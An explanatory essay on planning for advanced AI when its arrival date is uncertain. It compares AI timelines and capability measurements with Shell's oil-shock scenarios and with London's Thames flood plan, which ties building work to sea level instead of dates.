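# Planning for advanced AI without knowing when it will arrive

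## What it means to plan without a date

Planning without a date means deciding now how to meet an event whose timing nobody can yet know. Oil companies, flood engineers and water agencies developed many of the methods. People who work on artificial intelligence now apply them to the question of when AI will reach the abilities that would change work, science and security most. An estimate of that date is called a timeline, and timelines differ widely. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thought that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, put the midpoint of his estimate for the full automation of remote work at 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two estimates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay of March 2026, and concludes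 that there is too little evidence to establish the date. Ord focuses on transformative AI, which he defines as AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation, for instance by making half of all people permanently unemployable or by doubling the rate of technological progress.

Planning without a date is difficult because of lead time, the time a measure takes from decision to effect. Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have much influence because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for it to come out and then wait a year or more for readers to act on it. Founding a research field or changing career is also slow. Someone who starts such a project today cannot know whether AI will have transformed the world before the project has an effect, and someone who waits until the answer is clear will no longer have the years the project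 needs. The planners of London's flood defences dealt with the same difficulty by tying their measures to sea level instead of years.

### One claim, made in four ways

Statements about the future come in several kinds, and each kind can be wrong in a different way. The claim that AI agents complete month-long software projects unaided can be stated in all of these forms. An agent here is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps without a person directing each one. A month-long project is one that would take a skilled professional about 167 hours, however quickly the AI finishes it.

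A forecast gives a probability for an outcome that can later be checked. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits Cotra's 14 January forecast of the 50% time horizon of the best AI at the end of 2026. This horizon is the length of task, measured in the hours a human expert would need, at which an AI succeeds half the time. Her median estimate was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She considered a month-long horizon very unlikely. She based these estimates on the past rate of growth, which pointed to a little under 20 hours, and on a judgement that growth might recently have sped up. By 5 March she thought they were much too low. METR, the research organisation that makes these measurements and now employs Cotra, had measured a model from February at about 12 hours, and she guessed that the best AI's time horizon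 would pass 100 hours by December.

One surprising result cannot refute Cotra's forecast, which gave some probability to more than 40 hours. A forecaster does badly if events given a one-in-five chance happen much more often than that, and it takes many forecasts to see this. Someone must also be able to measure the outcome, and Cotra's question may never get a clean answer. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which holds the published figures, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The series stops at models from April 2026, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), and METR no longer actively updates it.

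An extrapolation extends a measured trend on the assumption that its causes will persist. Malo and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, found a doubling about every 129 days since 2023, and extended the line to 167 hours, which it reaches around September 2027. A line fitted to the slower growth since 2019 reaches 167 hours in November 2028. If agents must succeed four times in five instead of half the time, the two dates become September 2028 and August 2030. Malo and colleagues call their dates "an extrapolation, not a forecast", and they attach no probability to the trend's continuing. Their interval for the earliest date, April 2027 to February 2028, reflects only the variation among the models in their sample.

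Measurement error has little effect on such a trend line. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR calculated that measurements wrong by a factor of ten would move the arrival of an ability by only about two years, because a factor of ten is a little over three doublings and the horizon was then doubling slightly less than twice a year. A change in what drives the trend, such as a chip shortage or AI that speeds up its own development, would throw the forecast off far more. A longer or shorter doubling time would be evidence against the extrapolation, and the doubling time has already shortened once. When Malo and colleagues fitted the line only to leading models from before February 2025, all eight later leading models were above it.

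A scenario works out what would follow from a set of assumptions, without estimating how likely they are. For example, it might assume that agents can finish month-long projects but companies still want a person to read every change before it goes live. The bottleneck would then move from writing code to reviewing it, experienced reviewers would become scarce, and firms that sell software to customers who cannot check code would keep their business longer than the technology alone would suggest. If companies no longer wanted that review, the other conclusions would change too. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) consists of five such accounts for ministries to test policies against, and it omits likelihoods by design. A scenario is refuted if its parts contradict each other or if evidence shows that one of its links fails, for example that companies drop human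 review as soon as agents make fewer mistakes than the reviewers, but not merely because a different future arrives.

Speculation offers no mechanism, and no observation would count against it. "Sooner or later agents will build everything by themselves" is speculation, and so is the opposite view that real projects will always need a human spark, because its defenders can deny that any finished project was a real one. A prediction that evidence could disprove is respectable even if it turns out to be badly wrong. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison predicted that an AI-assisted web browser would not be realistic before 2029. Within the month the software company Cursor had used hundreds of agents to build one that worked, with some glitches, and Willison conceded that he might have been off by three years, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's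 hardest problems*.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want to keep a place for speculation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, they point out that science fiction explored cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed, and that stories may help with abrupt changes that no trend line shows. Stories do seem to be a source of ideas, but a planner can use one only after somebody has explained how its events could come about, which turns it into a scenario.

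All of this depends on what counts as a month-long project. On a generous definition, agents already complete them. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test built with METR, an AI must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the output must match the original's exactly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of some 2,000 tests. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original code in training, though agents also rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised. The larger caveat for planners is that an existing program is a perfect specification, which few real projects have. Agents did worse on other very long tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set them 20 such tasks in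 software and neighbouring fields, and the leading agents of June 2026 solved fewer than 30%.

Cotra questions whether task length is the right unit. Ten people can't split the work of fixing one small bug, but they can split a month-long project, so the project may be a bundle of shorter tasks. If so, agents that reliably manage 80 hours of work could take on projects of any size by splitting them up. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

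### What makes an imagined future realistic

A realistic scenario starts from a mechanism already at work. For long software projects, one candidate is the division of labour that Cotra describes, and Cursor's browser is an early example. Cursor's engineers first let equal agents coordinate through a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three, spent most of their time waiting, and avoided the hard problems. The engineers then assigned some agents to plan, others to carry out single pieces, and one to judge whether the whole was finished. The Decoder reports that this arrangement produced the browser. A scenario in which bigger teams of agents take on bigger projects extends what people have already seen, so it deserves much more trust than one that depends on an ability nobody has seen even in a weak form.

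The parts of a scenario must also fit together. For its first set of AI scenarios, the Government Office for Science chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Its analysts checked every outcome against every other and threw out the implausible or incoherent combinations. Experts then voted for five of the remaining 13. The consistency check would rule out a future in which agents do most of a country's software work while hardly any company uses them.

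A realistic account allows for the time adoption takes. Malo and colleagues list the costs a customer takes on by building software instead of buying it: writing it, verifying it, moving over from the old system, hosting, maintenance, and the expected cost of failures. Better agents should make writing the software cheaper, but whether they will also reduce the other costs is an open empirical question. An account in which every cost falls at once leaves out the slow part of adoption.

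It should also be possible to order events without naming years, for example by placing a step after agents can finish month-long projects from a written specification and before companies let them run without review. Sarma and colleagues propose that government planners revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios once AI systems can autonomously complete multiweek software engineering projects. An event works better than a year here because it comes sooner if progress is fast and later if it is slow. But the wording has to be exact. The gotree result may already meet a literal reading of this condition, while a planner thinking of ordinary commercial projects with vague requirements would say it has not been met.

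### Ability, use and effect

People discussing AI often confuse three events that can happen years apart. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast the capability, while economists mostly forecast its economic effects. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

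Software already shows gaps between AI's measured ability, its performance at real work and its effect on what firms invest in. While measured ability rose sharply, the share of US software investment going to programs firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, and the share going to packaged software rose, as Malo and colleagues report from the national accounts. Those accounts value in-house software by what developers earn, so they would not capture the same staff building more. Still, in a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because coding agents let its own staff build what was needed. Even a high test score does not establish that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on Epoch AI's own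 work tasks, and none met the institute's standard for employees.

It is much harder to say how long the gaps will last. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues cite this history but suggest that AI could spread faster, because software spreads over the internet almost at once, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. Expert opinion is not much help either. In one survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as the median year for machines that can do every task better than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to deployment, but elsewhere they attribute the difference between the dates to how the question is framed, so it is poor evidence about the pace of adoption.

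The stage a planner should watch depends on the decision. Security measures have to respond to what AI is able to do, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people use it. Policies for jobs and schools can respond to AI's effects on the economy. The Government Office for Science made a similar distinction when it updated its scenarios in 2026. It took job losses out of its adoption category so that analysts would not confuse how widely people use AI with how it affects employment.

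### Risk, deep uncertainty and two mistakes

Under ordinary risk, people know the possible outcomes and roughly how likely each one is. An insurer cannot tell which houses will burn next year but knows from past years about how many will. Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers do not know the probabilities or the model that produces them, or cannot agree on them. The arrival of advanced AI is deeply uncertain because there are no earlier arrivals to count. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some expect today's methods to produce advanced AI with more computing power, while others think new ideas are needed first.

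Whether to use probabilities at all is disputed. The Government Office for Science holds that calculating them cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. Ord uses them and argues in the Forethought essay that everyone should spread them broadly over many possible arrival years. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because even a broad spread is one person's estimate, and a plan that works only if that estimate is right is nearly as fragile as a plan built on a single date. This is the argument for a robust plan, which does acceptably well across many futures even if it is best in none. A California water agency compared such plans by their regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out in a given future than the best choice for that future.

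Ord warns against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible timeline one likes best. He expects many government ministers to do this when an expert explains the range to them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it will not because the experts also consider a quiet year credible. A quiet year is the more likely outcome, but the mayor is wrong to prepare only for that.

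Waiting for the uncertainty to go away is just as common a mistake. Ord grants that waiting sometimes works, but he expects the uncertainty about AI to last until events are upon us and only knee-jerk responses are left. Early action on poor information can also waste money, though, and some measures can wait. Sarma and colleagues think workforce policy can respond to job losses and productivity changes as they appear. Such waiting is sound if the planner has decided beforehand which signal to wait for and has a measure that can still take effect in time once the signal comes.

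## Shell's oil scenarios, and what experiments say scenarios do to judgement

In the early 1970s planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell became sure that a disruption of the oil supply was coming, though they could not say when. They used scenarios to get Shell's managers to prepare for it. Government agencies in the United States and France had used scenarios since the 1950s for policies whose effects would last for decades (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*). Shell learned the method from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who founded the Hudson Institute and sold his methods to companies. The Shell executive Edward Newland began working with Kahn's institute in the late 1960s. Pierre Wack, an economist who had tried the technique at Shell's French subsidiary, joined Newland in London in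 1971.

Since 1965 Shell had relied on a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed more of the same. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argues that such forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. The world often does not change, so companies trust the forecasts until it does.

### Separating the settled from the open

Wack's early scenarios did not help managers make decisions. For France he combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the state would keep favouring national oil companies, and got four futures. In 1971 the London team wrote four more for the whole oil business: a future without surprises, one in which producer governments tripled their tax on oil, one with half the expected economic growth, and one with more coal and nuclear power. Each was consistent, but Shell's top managers, who already knew that growth might be high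 or low, could not draw any strategy from them.

The team then looked for what Wack calls predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain knows that something extraordinary will happen within two days at Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, then three or four days later at Allahabad, and two days after that at Benares.

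To find the equivalent for oil, the planners asked what each exporting government would want if it acted in its own interest. Iran's production would outrun new discoveries after about five years, so they expected Iran to stop expanding output and try to raise prices. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground kept its value better than money in the bank. No exporter had both large reserves and a large need for cash, so none had a motive to pump as much as the forecasts required. Meanwhile, demand was climbing. American gas production levelled off in 1972, new nuclear plants were not arriving fast enough, and Japan's oil consumption was growing by some 20% a year.

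By 1973 the team treated it as settled that oil prices would rise rapidly during the decade and that exporters would hold back production for political reasons. It left open how soon this would happen, how high prices would go and how governments would respond. The oil case is weaker than the Ganges one because in the Ganges example the rain has already fallen, whereas the planners had to infer what the Iranian and Saudi governments would want.

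### Changing what managers took for granted

In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios to top management. In three of them supply broke down around 1975, when the Teheran agreement between the oil companies and the exporters was due for renegotiation. The other three avoided the break, mainly to show how much that would require. One needed ten years of low growth. Another assumed, without much justification, that everybody would muddle through. The most instructive was the "three-miracles" scenario, which managers who expected business as usual were implicitly counting on. Explorers would have to find enormous reserves in every oil region at once, exporters would have to deplete those reserves happily to suit their customers, and there could be no war, accident or peak in demand, because there would be no spare capacity to cover it.

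Top management decided to extend scenario planning and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. Lower in the company, however, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He concluded that managers decide within a mental model of the world, which he called their microcosm, and that even a good document has no effect unless it changes that model. This lesson shaped his later work.

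The 1973 scenarios therefore addressed the worries of particular managers. The planners compared Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. They warned exploration managers that they would soon lose most of their concessions, and refiners and marketers that their industry would soon become a low-growth one.

Shell's planners also found a way to test preparations without agreeing on when the shock would come. Two "phantom" scenarios delayed the disruption by five years, roughly the time needed to bring a new oil facility into service, and by 15 years, the time needed to pay one off. The planners used these to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a shock that came that late. They also simulated the shock before, during and after the next economic downturn to see how badly a given preparation would turn out if the shock came at a bad moment.

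### Did the scenarios give Shell an advantage?

The embargo came in October 1973, about two years earlier than the scenarios had assumed. Shell has long presented the episode as a triumph. In a booklet on 40 years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) credits them with having "sowed seeds for strategic success". In a later example from the introduction to Wack's article, other companies stockpiled oil after the Iran-Iraq war began, while Shell sold its excess before prices collapsed.

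Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, also considers the scenarios a huge advantage, but he reports much that counts against them. According to Jefferson (2022), *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, even the highest scenario in Shell's January 1973 book had oil at only $6.15 a barrel. He had privately guessed $10 to $12, which he says was in line with the actual rise. Wack writes that the simulations led Shell to prepare for a much more serious economic decline than it would otherwise have expected. But Jefferson remembers that the operating companies were still surprised by how hard the shock hit growth and inflation, and that the estimates circulating when he arrived were too optimistic. Both men were judging their own work years or decades later, so neither account is conclusive.

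The clearest case of a scenario changing what Shell bought is a failed investment in nuclear power. In the early scenarios, rising oil prices favoured coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell paid heavily for half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought out Shell's share in 1981. The scenario was right that oil prices would rise, but Jefferson notes that some colleagues had seen warnings about long construction times as early as 1971.

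Historians disagree about how much the scenarios influenced Shell. Bretton Fosbrook doubts that they affected its operational strategy and attributes much of their fame to business schools and self-promotion. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, accepts much of this but concludes from Wack's papers that his work did influence the company. Turnbull also argues that Shell used its crisis scenario to steer British policy towards saving energy and away from nationalisation, and points out that other oil companies were warning governments of shortages too. Shell's foresight is therefore not evidence that scenarios made the difference. It is also hard to credit the scenarios with convincing Shell's own managers, since by Wack's account the events of October convinced those who still doubted.

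### More convincing, less probable

Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the reserves needed for 1985 at 30% in each oil province. If the finds are independent, the chance of succeeding in all of them is 9% for two provinces, 2.7% for three and under 1% for four. Managers had not thought of business as usual as depending on several conditions all holding, and Wack's scenario made them look at those conditions.

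The same arithmetic applies to gloomy stories. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 40% chance that exporters will cut production within three years. If they do, there is a 50% chance that prices double. If prices double, there is a 60% chance of a recession, and in a recession, a 50% chance that governments ration petrol. The probability of both the cut and doubled prices is then 20%, that of the story up to the recession is 12%, and that of the whole story is 6%. Adding an event can never raise a story's probability, because the longer story happens only if the shorter one does. But it can make the story more convincing, because each event helps explain the next.

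Someone who thinks the whole chain more likely than petrol rationing alone commits the conjunction fallacy, which means judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. Rationing could also follow from a war or a refinery strike, so it must be at least as likely as the chain that ends in it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named the fallacy, found it among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations with the United States would then break down. On average, it gave a higher figure than another group gave for the breakdown alone.

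Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, argued that this error can be useful. Managers are often overconfident and leave out futures they find strange. A detailed story makes such a future feel likelier, so one bias offsets the other. This helps only if the manager had underrated that future, and the story will feel just as convincing to a manager who had not.

### Experiments on confidence

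Schoemaker tested how a scenario exercise affected MBA students' estimates. The students chose quantities relevant to a strategic issue, such as profit margin or market share, and for each gave a best estimate and a range they were 90% sure would contain the true value. After the exercise they gave wider ranges. He had no control group, so some of the widening may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

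Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did include people who saw no scenario. Their 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two or none and then forecast quantities such as the world population over the next 50 years. Reading any scenario made them more confident, and reading two that conflicted did not make them less confident than reading one. This does not necessarily conflict with Schoemaker's result, though Phadnis and colleagues treat the two as opposites. Confidence and the width of the range people give are separate measures, and Kuhn and Sniezek found that the number and type of scenarios affected the range as well. It also probably matters that Schoemaker's students worked through scenarios on issues they had chosen, while Kuhn and Sniezek's only read them.

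Scenarios can distort experts' judgement too. In *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which specialists imagined in growing detail how the futures of Canada and Japan could unfold. They ended up giving too much probability to too many outcomes, so that chances which should have added up to 100% added up to more. The scenarios drew their attention to possibilities but did not help them weigh one against another. The overestimation was greater among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big one. Open-mindedness seems to make people more vulnerable to this error, although the foxes were otherwise the better forecasters.

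### Experiments on choices

The best evidence on practitioners comes from Phadnis and colleagues, who ran one-day workshops for American transport agencies with real investments to rank. Executives, government planners and other invited experts first stated whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts, within each type of organisation, to one of three or four scenarios. The experts answered again after discussing their scenario in a group, and a third time after hearing from all the groups.

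In a scenario exercise at an ocean port, experts changed 198 of 285 judgements, but their average confidence stayed at 81%. They mostly changed their minds in the direction of the scenario they had worked on. Where a group had rated an investment useful in its scenario, 39 of the 62 changed judgements became more favourable, and where it had rated the investment wasteful, 48 of 70 became less favourable. Experts who began fully certain changed only 19 of 52 judgements. This evidence is somewhat circular, because the ratings came from the same people whose opinions the researchers were tracking. Still, it is a reason for even expert readers to be careful with a single vivid story, such as AI 2027, which describes rapid progress in AI with specific dates.

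The third workshop, at a federal agency, is the most relevant to planning without a date. Its 27 experts chose between committing to specific projects and investing more flexibly. Over the workshop, support for specific projects fell from 65% of 351 recommendations to 50%, while support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%. The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The questionnaire also pointed out which options were flexible. And because the 351 recommendations came from only 27 people, they are much weaker evidence than recommendations from 351 people would be.

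Laboratory studies have mostly tested students, and their results are mixed. In Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning made participants less susceptible to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did, although according to Phadnis and colleagues the students rated that quality themselves. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a strategy game in which players had to abandon an approach that had stopped working. Analysing several scenarios helped them do so by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, though how much it helped depended on their earlier performance. By contrast, *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*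 presents an experiment on product demand in which adding such scenarios to past sales figures could worsen both forecasts and production decisions.

A newer experiment tested the wording of the instructions. The standard method asks for extreme outcomes that are still plausible, on the theory that people will then include futures they would leave out if asked what was probable. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked 264 online participants with degrees for high and low values of British house prices and coronavirus deaths. Some were asked for probable values, some for plausible ones and some for surprising ones. The median house price at the time was about £264,000. People asked for surprising values gave highs and lows that were on average £174,000 to £213,000 apart, depending on how complex a diagram of causes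 they saw. The gaps were £83,000 to £100,000 for "plausible" and £66,000 to £85,000 for "probable". For deaths, "surprising" again widened the range, although a few enormous guesses seem to account for much of the increase, and "plausible" did not differ significantly from "probable".

The experiment did not score accuracy, and wider ranges are not automatically better. But it raises a problem for filters like the Government Office for Science's, which removed implausible combinations of events. Such a filter may remove whatever feels improbable, including some of the surprises that scenarios are supposed to catch. The people running an exercise also influence what it produces. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* summarises laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and students imagined dramatically different futures after exposure to real but one-sided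 views of the business environment.

Nobody has shown that scenarios make organisations more successful. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found in 2001 that firms using them grew faster and earned more, but stronger firms may be more likely to employ scenario planners. One-day workshops also don't test what Shell did over many years. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) think Shell's later scenarios had far more impact than the famous early ones because senior leaders took responsibility for them, and that the practice became established only after Shell had trained staff and redesigned its planning system. This is plausible, but it is based on one company's history, with no comparison company. Research has hardly addressed uncertainty about timing. Phadnis and colleagues fixed the horizon at 30 years, Kuhn and Sniezek at 50, and Derbyshire and colleagues at a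 year or less. None of them asked people to prepare for an event that might come in two years or in 20, which was the purpose of Shell's phantom scenarios.

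## The Thames flood plan, tied to sea level instead of years

Shell's planners could work out how much they would regret preparing too early, but they couldn't measure how close the oil shock was. London's flood planners can track the threat they face, because the sea rises slowly and tide gauges record it. So the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, wrote a plan that runs to 2100 and ties major building work to the water level. It began the project in 2002, published the plan in 2012 and completed its first full revision in 2023.

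The main danger is a storm surge. Low air pressure over the Atlantic lets the sea beneath it rise, and as the raised water travels down the North Sea, the narrowing gap between England and the continent pushes it higher. A surge can add 1 to 3 m to the tide in the Thames. Flooding from a surge in 1953 led the government to build the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that operators raise across the river at Woolwich in east London. It opened 31 years later, in 1984. Earlier improvements to the flood defences had also followed disasters, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100*.

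The barrier protects the city to its west from surges, so the river walls there only have to hold back ordinary high tides. East of the barrier, the walls have to withstand surges too. As the sea rises, a surge will one day be too high for the barrier or the eastern walls. Long before that, ordinary high tides will threaten the western walls more often, so operators will have to close the barrier more often. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, which makes the barrier less reliable. The Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) allows for at most 50 closures a year.

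### Measures in order of sea level

In 2012 the agency expected the sea in the Thames to rise by 20 to 90 cm over the century. It could not say how much melting polar ice would add, and put the extreme rise at 2 m, which it thought highly unlikely. It also set a worst case for the highest water level, including storm surge. This was initially 4.2 m above today's level, but new research with the Met Office and others lowered it to 2.7 m. The planners used the worst case to find where their options would fail, but did not design for it from the start.

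To deal with such a range, the agency drew up four alternative sequences of smaller steps: improving the existing walls and barrier, adding marshes that store floodwater, building a new barrier further downstream, or building a barrier with locks so that ships could pass while the gates were shut. It rejected building a single huge defence immediately because that would be expensive, would damage the environment, and could prove a "white elephant" if the sea rose more slowly than predicted.

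In the first version of the improvement sequence, a sea level rise of 20 to 30 cm would call for raising the smaller defences. At 60 to 70 cm, operators would turn the barrier's gates past their usual closed position to hold back higher water, and builders would restore high temporary walls upstream. At 80 to 90 cm, the barrier would need improving. The whole sequence would cope with a rise of about 2.3 m. A rise of 4.2 m would have required a barrage, which shuts out the tide permanently, but the agency dropped that option for this century when it lowered its worst case.

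The planned sequences of work are the same until sea level rises by more than about 50 cm. In the 2012 timetable, the improvement and new-barrier options involve the same work until 2070. Switching to the worst case changed the ranking of the long-term options but not the immediate decisions, so the agency could start work without deciding which scenario to expect.

The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators. Some are physical, such as mean sea level, peak surge height, river floods, erosion, the area of mudflat and saltmarsh, the condition of the walls, and how often the Thames Barrier closes. Others concern development on the floodplain, planning decisions and public attitudes to flood risk. The relevant indicators vary with the work, so work on the eastern walls depends on surge height, for example, and work on the western walls on the number of barrier closures. The agency checks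 the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, or sooner if one of them changes sharply.

Councils and the thousands of wall owners need dates to work to, so the Environment Agency also publishes deadlines. It sets these by converting sea levels into years using current projections. Under its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the heights to which owners must raise their defences stay the same even if the deadlines move.

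### Working back from a threshold

Suppose some defences suffice until the sea has risen by 100 cm, and replacing them takes 25 years. Work has to start while there is still room for the rise that will happen during those 25 years. At 8 mm a year that rise is 20 cm, so work must start at 80 cm. At 16 mm a year it is 40 cm, and work must start at 60 cm. In general:

starting level = threshold − (rate of rise × lead time)

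The decision point is the sea level at which work must start. Planners can calculate it from the threshold, the lead time and the current rate of rise, without a calendar date. If the sea started from zero and rose steadily, it would reach the decision point after 100 years at the slower rate and after 37.5 years at the faster one. Planners who disagreed about which rate to expect could still adopt the same rule and use tide gauge readings to decide when to act.

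Dividing the remaining margin by the rate of sea level rise gives the number of years left, and work must start when that number falls to the lead time. At 70 cm, for example, the margin is 30 cm, which would last 37.5 years at 8 mm a year and just under 19 at 16 mm a year. Work can still wait at the slower rate, but at the faster rate the time left is already shorter than the lead time.

Using the current rate works only if it stays roughly constant. If the sea is rising by 8 mm a year and the rate grows by 0.2 mm every year, the sea will rise by about 26 cm during the 25 years of work instead of 20 cm, so the decision point is 74 cm. Strictly, the formula should use the average rate over the lead time, which planners have to estimate.

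### What the 2023 review changed

The Environment Agency moved the deadline for raising the western walls from 2065 to 2050. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) attributes the change to more frequent closures of the barrier, which suggested that the walls would need raising sooner. The sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had assumed, which gave no reason to replace the barrier before 2070. When the agency announced the revision, however, it emphasized accelerating sea-level rise and improved climate models. An earlier check, reported in the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea had risen about 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan had projected.

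These accounts are compatible because gate closures can increase much faster than sea level. Moderately high tides are more common than very high ones, so each extra centimetre of sea level brings more tides up to the height at which operators must close the gates than the previous centimetre did. A planner who watched only mean sea level would have missed the faster increase in closures.

The agency also moved the deadline for choosing what will replace or upgrade the barrier from 2050 to 2040. The new arrangements still had to be working by 2070, but the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that planning and approval need more time before construction can begin. This increased the time allowed between choice and completion from 20 years to 30. For the eastern walls, the agency kept the 2040 deadline but raised the planning time from five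 years to between 10 and 15, which moves the start of planning from about 2035 to between 2025 and 2030. In both cases, the agency's original forecast of the lead time had been too short.

The agency also made a revision that made the task less urgent, halving its estimate of the mudflat and saltmarsh that the estuary would lose, from 1,200 hectares to 598.

### Keeping later choices open

The Thames plan is an early example of what is now a general method, set out in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013) by the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues. Planners start by asking under what conditions the existing policy would stop meeting its goals, a point called an adaptation tipping point, rather than optimising for the most likely future. They then do the same for every measure that could follow it. They draw the results as a map like that of an underground railway.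 Each line is a measure and ends where that measure is no longer enough, and the stations show where planners can switch to another.

The map's horizontal axis can show sea level, with a scale of years beneath it for each scenario. If the sea rises faster, the years sit closer together, but the lines don't move. Planners choose first steps that keep many lines reachable, and agree on the indicators and triggers for changing lines. AI laboratories use a related idea when they tie safety measures to what their models can do.

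Keeping the ability to switch options later usually means spending money or reserving land now. The Environment Agency recommends foundations strong enough to let engineers raise the walls again, although these cost more at first. It also needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one. The two areas where a new barrier might go, both downstream of the present one, cover 4 and 7 square kilometres in an estuary where demand for land is very high. In 2023 the agency found that the costs and benefits of the options were much closer than it had thought, so it kept all of them instead of only the two it had favoured. It will reassess them by 2030.

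Whichever option the agency picks in 2040, it expects to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120. Raising the western walls again would change the riverside too much, so operators would eventually have to keep out many ordinary tides instead. A new barrier without locks, or an upgrade of the present one, would have to be convertible to this design.

### When the warning is too short

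A trigger works only if the margin left when it fires is larger than the rise that can happen before the new defences are ready. That period includes the wait for the next review as well as construction. If reviews are ten years apart, the sea in the illustrative case could pass 80 cm just after one review and, at 8 mm a year, reach 88 cm by the next. The defences would then be up to ten years late unless the planners had set the trigger at 72 cm or acted between reviews.

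The rate may also jump. If it doubled from 8 to 16 mm a year just after work began at 80 cm, the remaining 20 cm would last only 12.5 years, and the new defences would be finished 12.5 years too late. Planners can avoid this delay by always starting at 60 cm, but if the rate never doubled, they would finish 25 years earlier than necessary. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the flooding would be and how much more it costs to build early.

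The frightening possibility for sea level is that ice sheets become unstable. A study led by the Met Office and the University of Bristol projected a rise around Britain of 0.4 to 0.6 m by 2100 and 1.2 to 1.8 m by 2300. In its "reasonable worst-case scenario", however, the sea rises by more than 15 m by 2300, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026). Spread evenly over the time left, 15 m would be about 55 mm a year, twelve times the rate the agency measured up to 2014. At that rate, the sea would rise by more than 1.6 m during a 30-year project, and no trigger based on recent measurements would give enough notice.

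Noise makes the rate of sea level rise hard to measure. If yearly average sea levels scatter by about 3 cm around the trend, the slope of a straight line fitted to ten years of readings has a standard error of 3.3 mm a year. An error of that size shifts the decision point for a 25-year project by 8 cm. Twenty years of readings reduce the error to 1.2 mm a year and the shift to 3 cm. But half of the readings in the longer record are more than ten years old, so it responds more slowly when the rate changes, and waiting for a clear signal uses up some of the margin.

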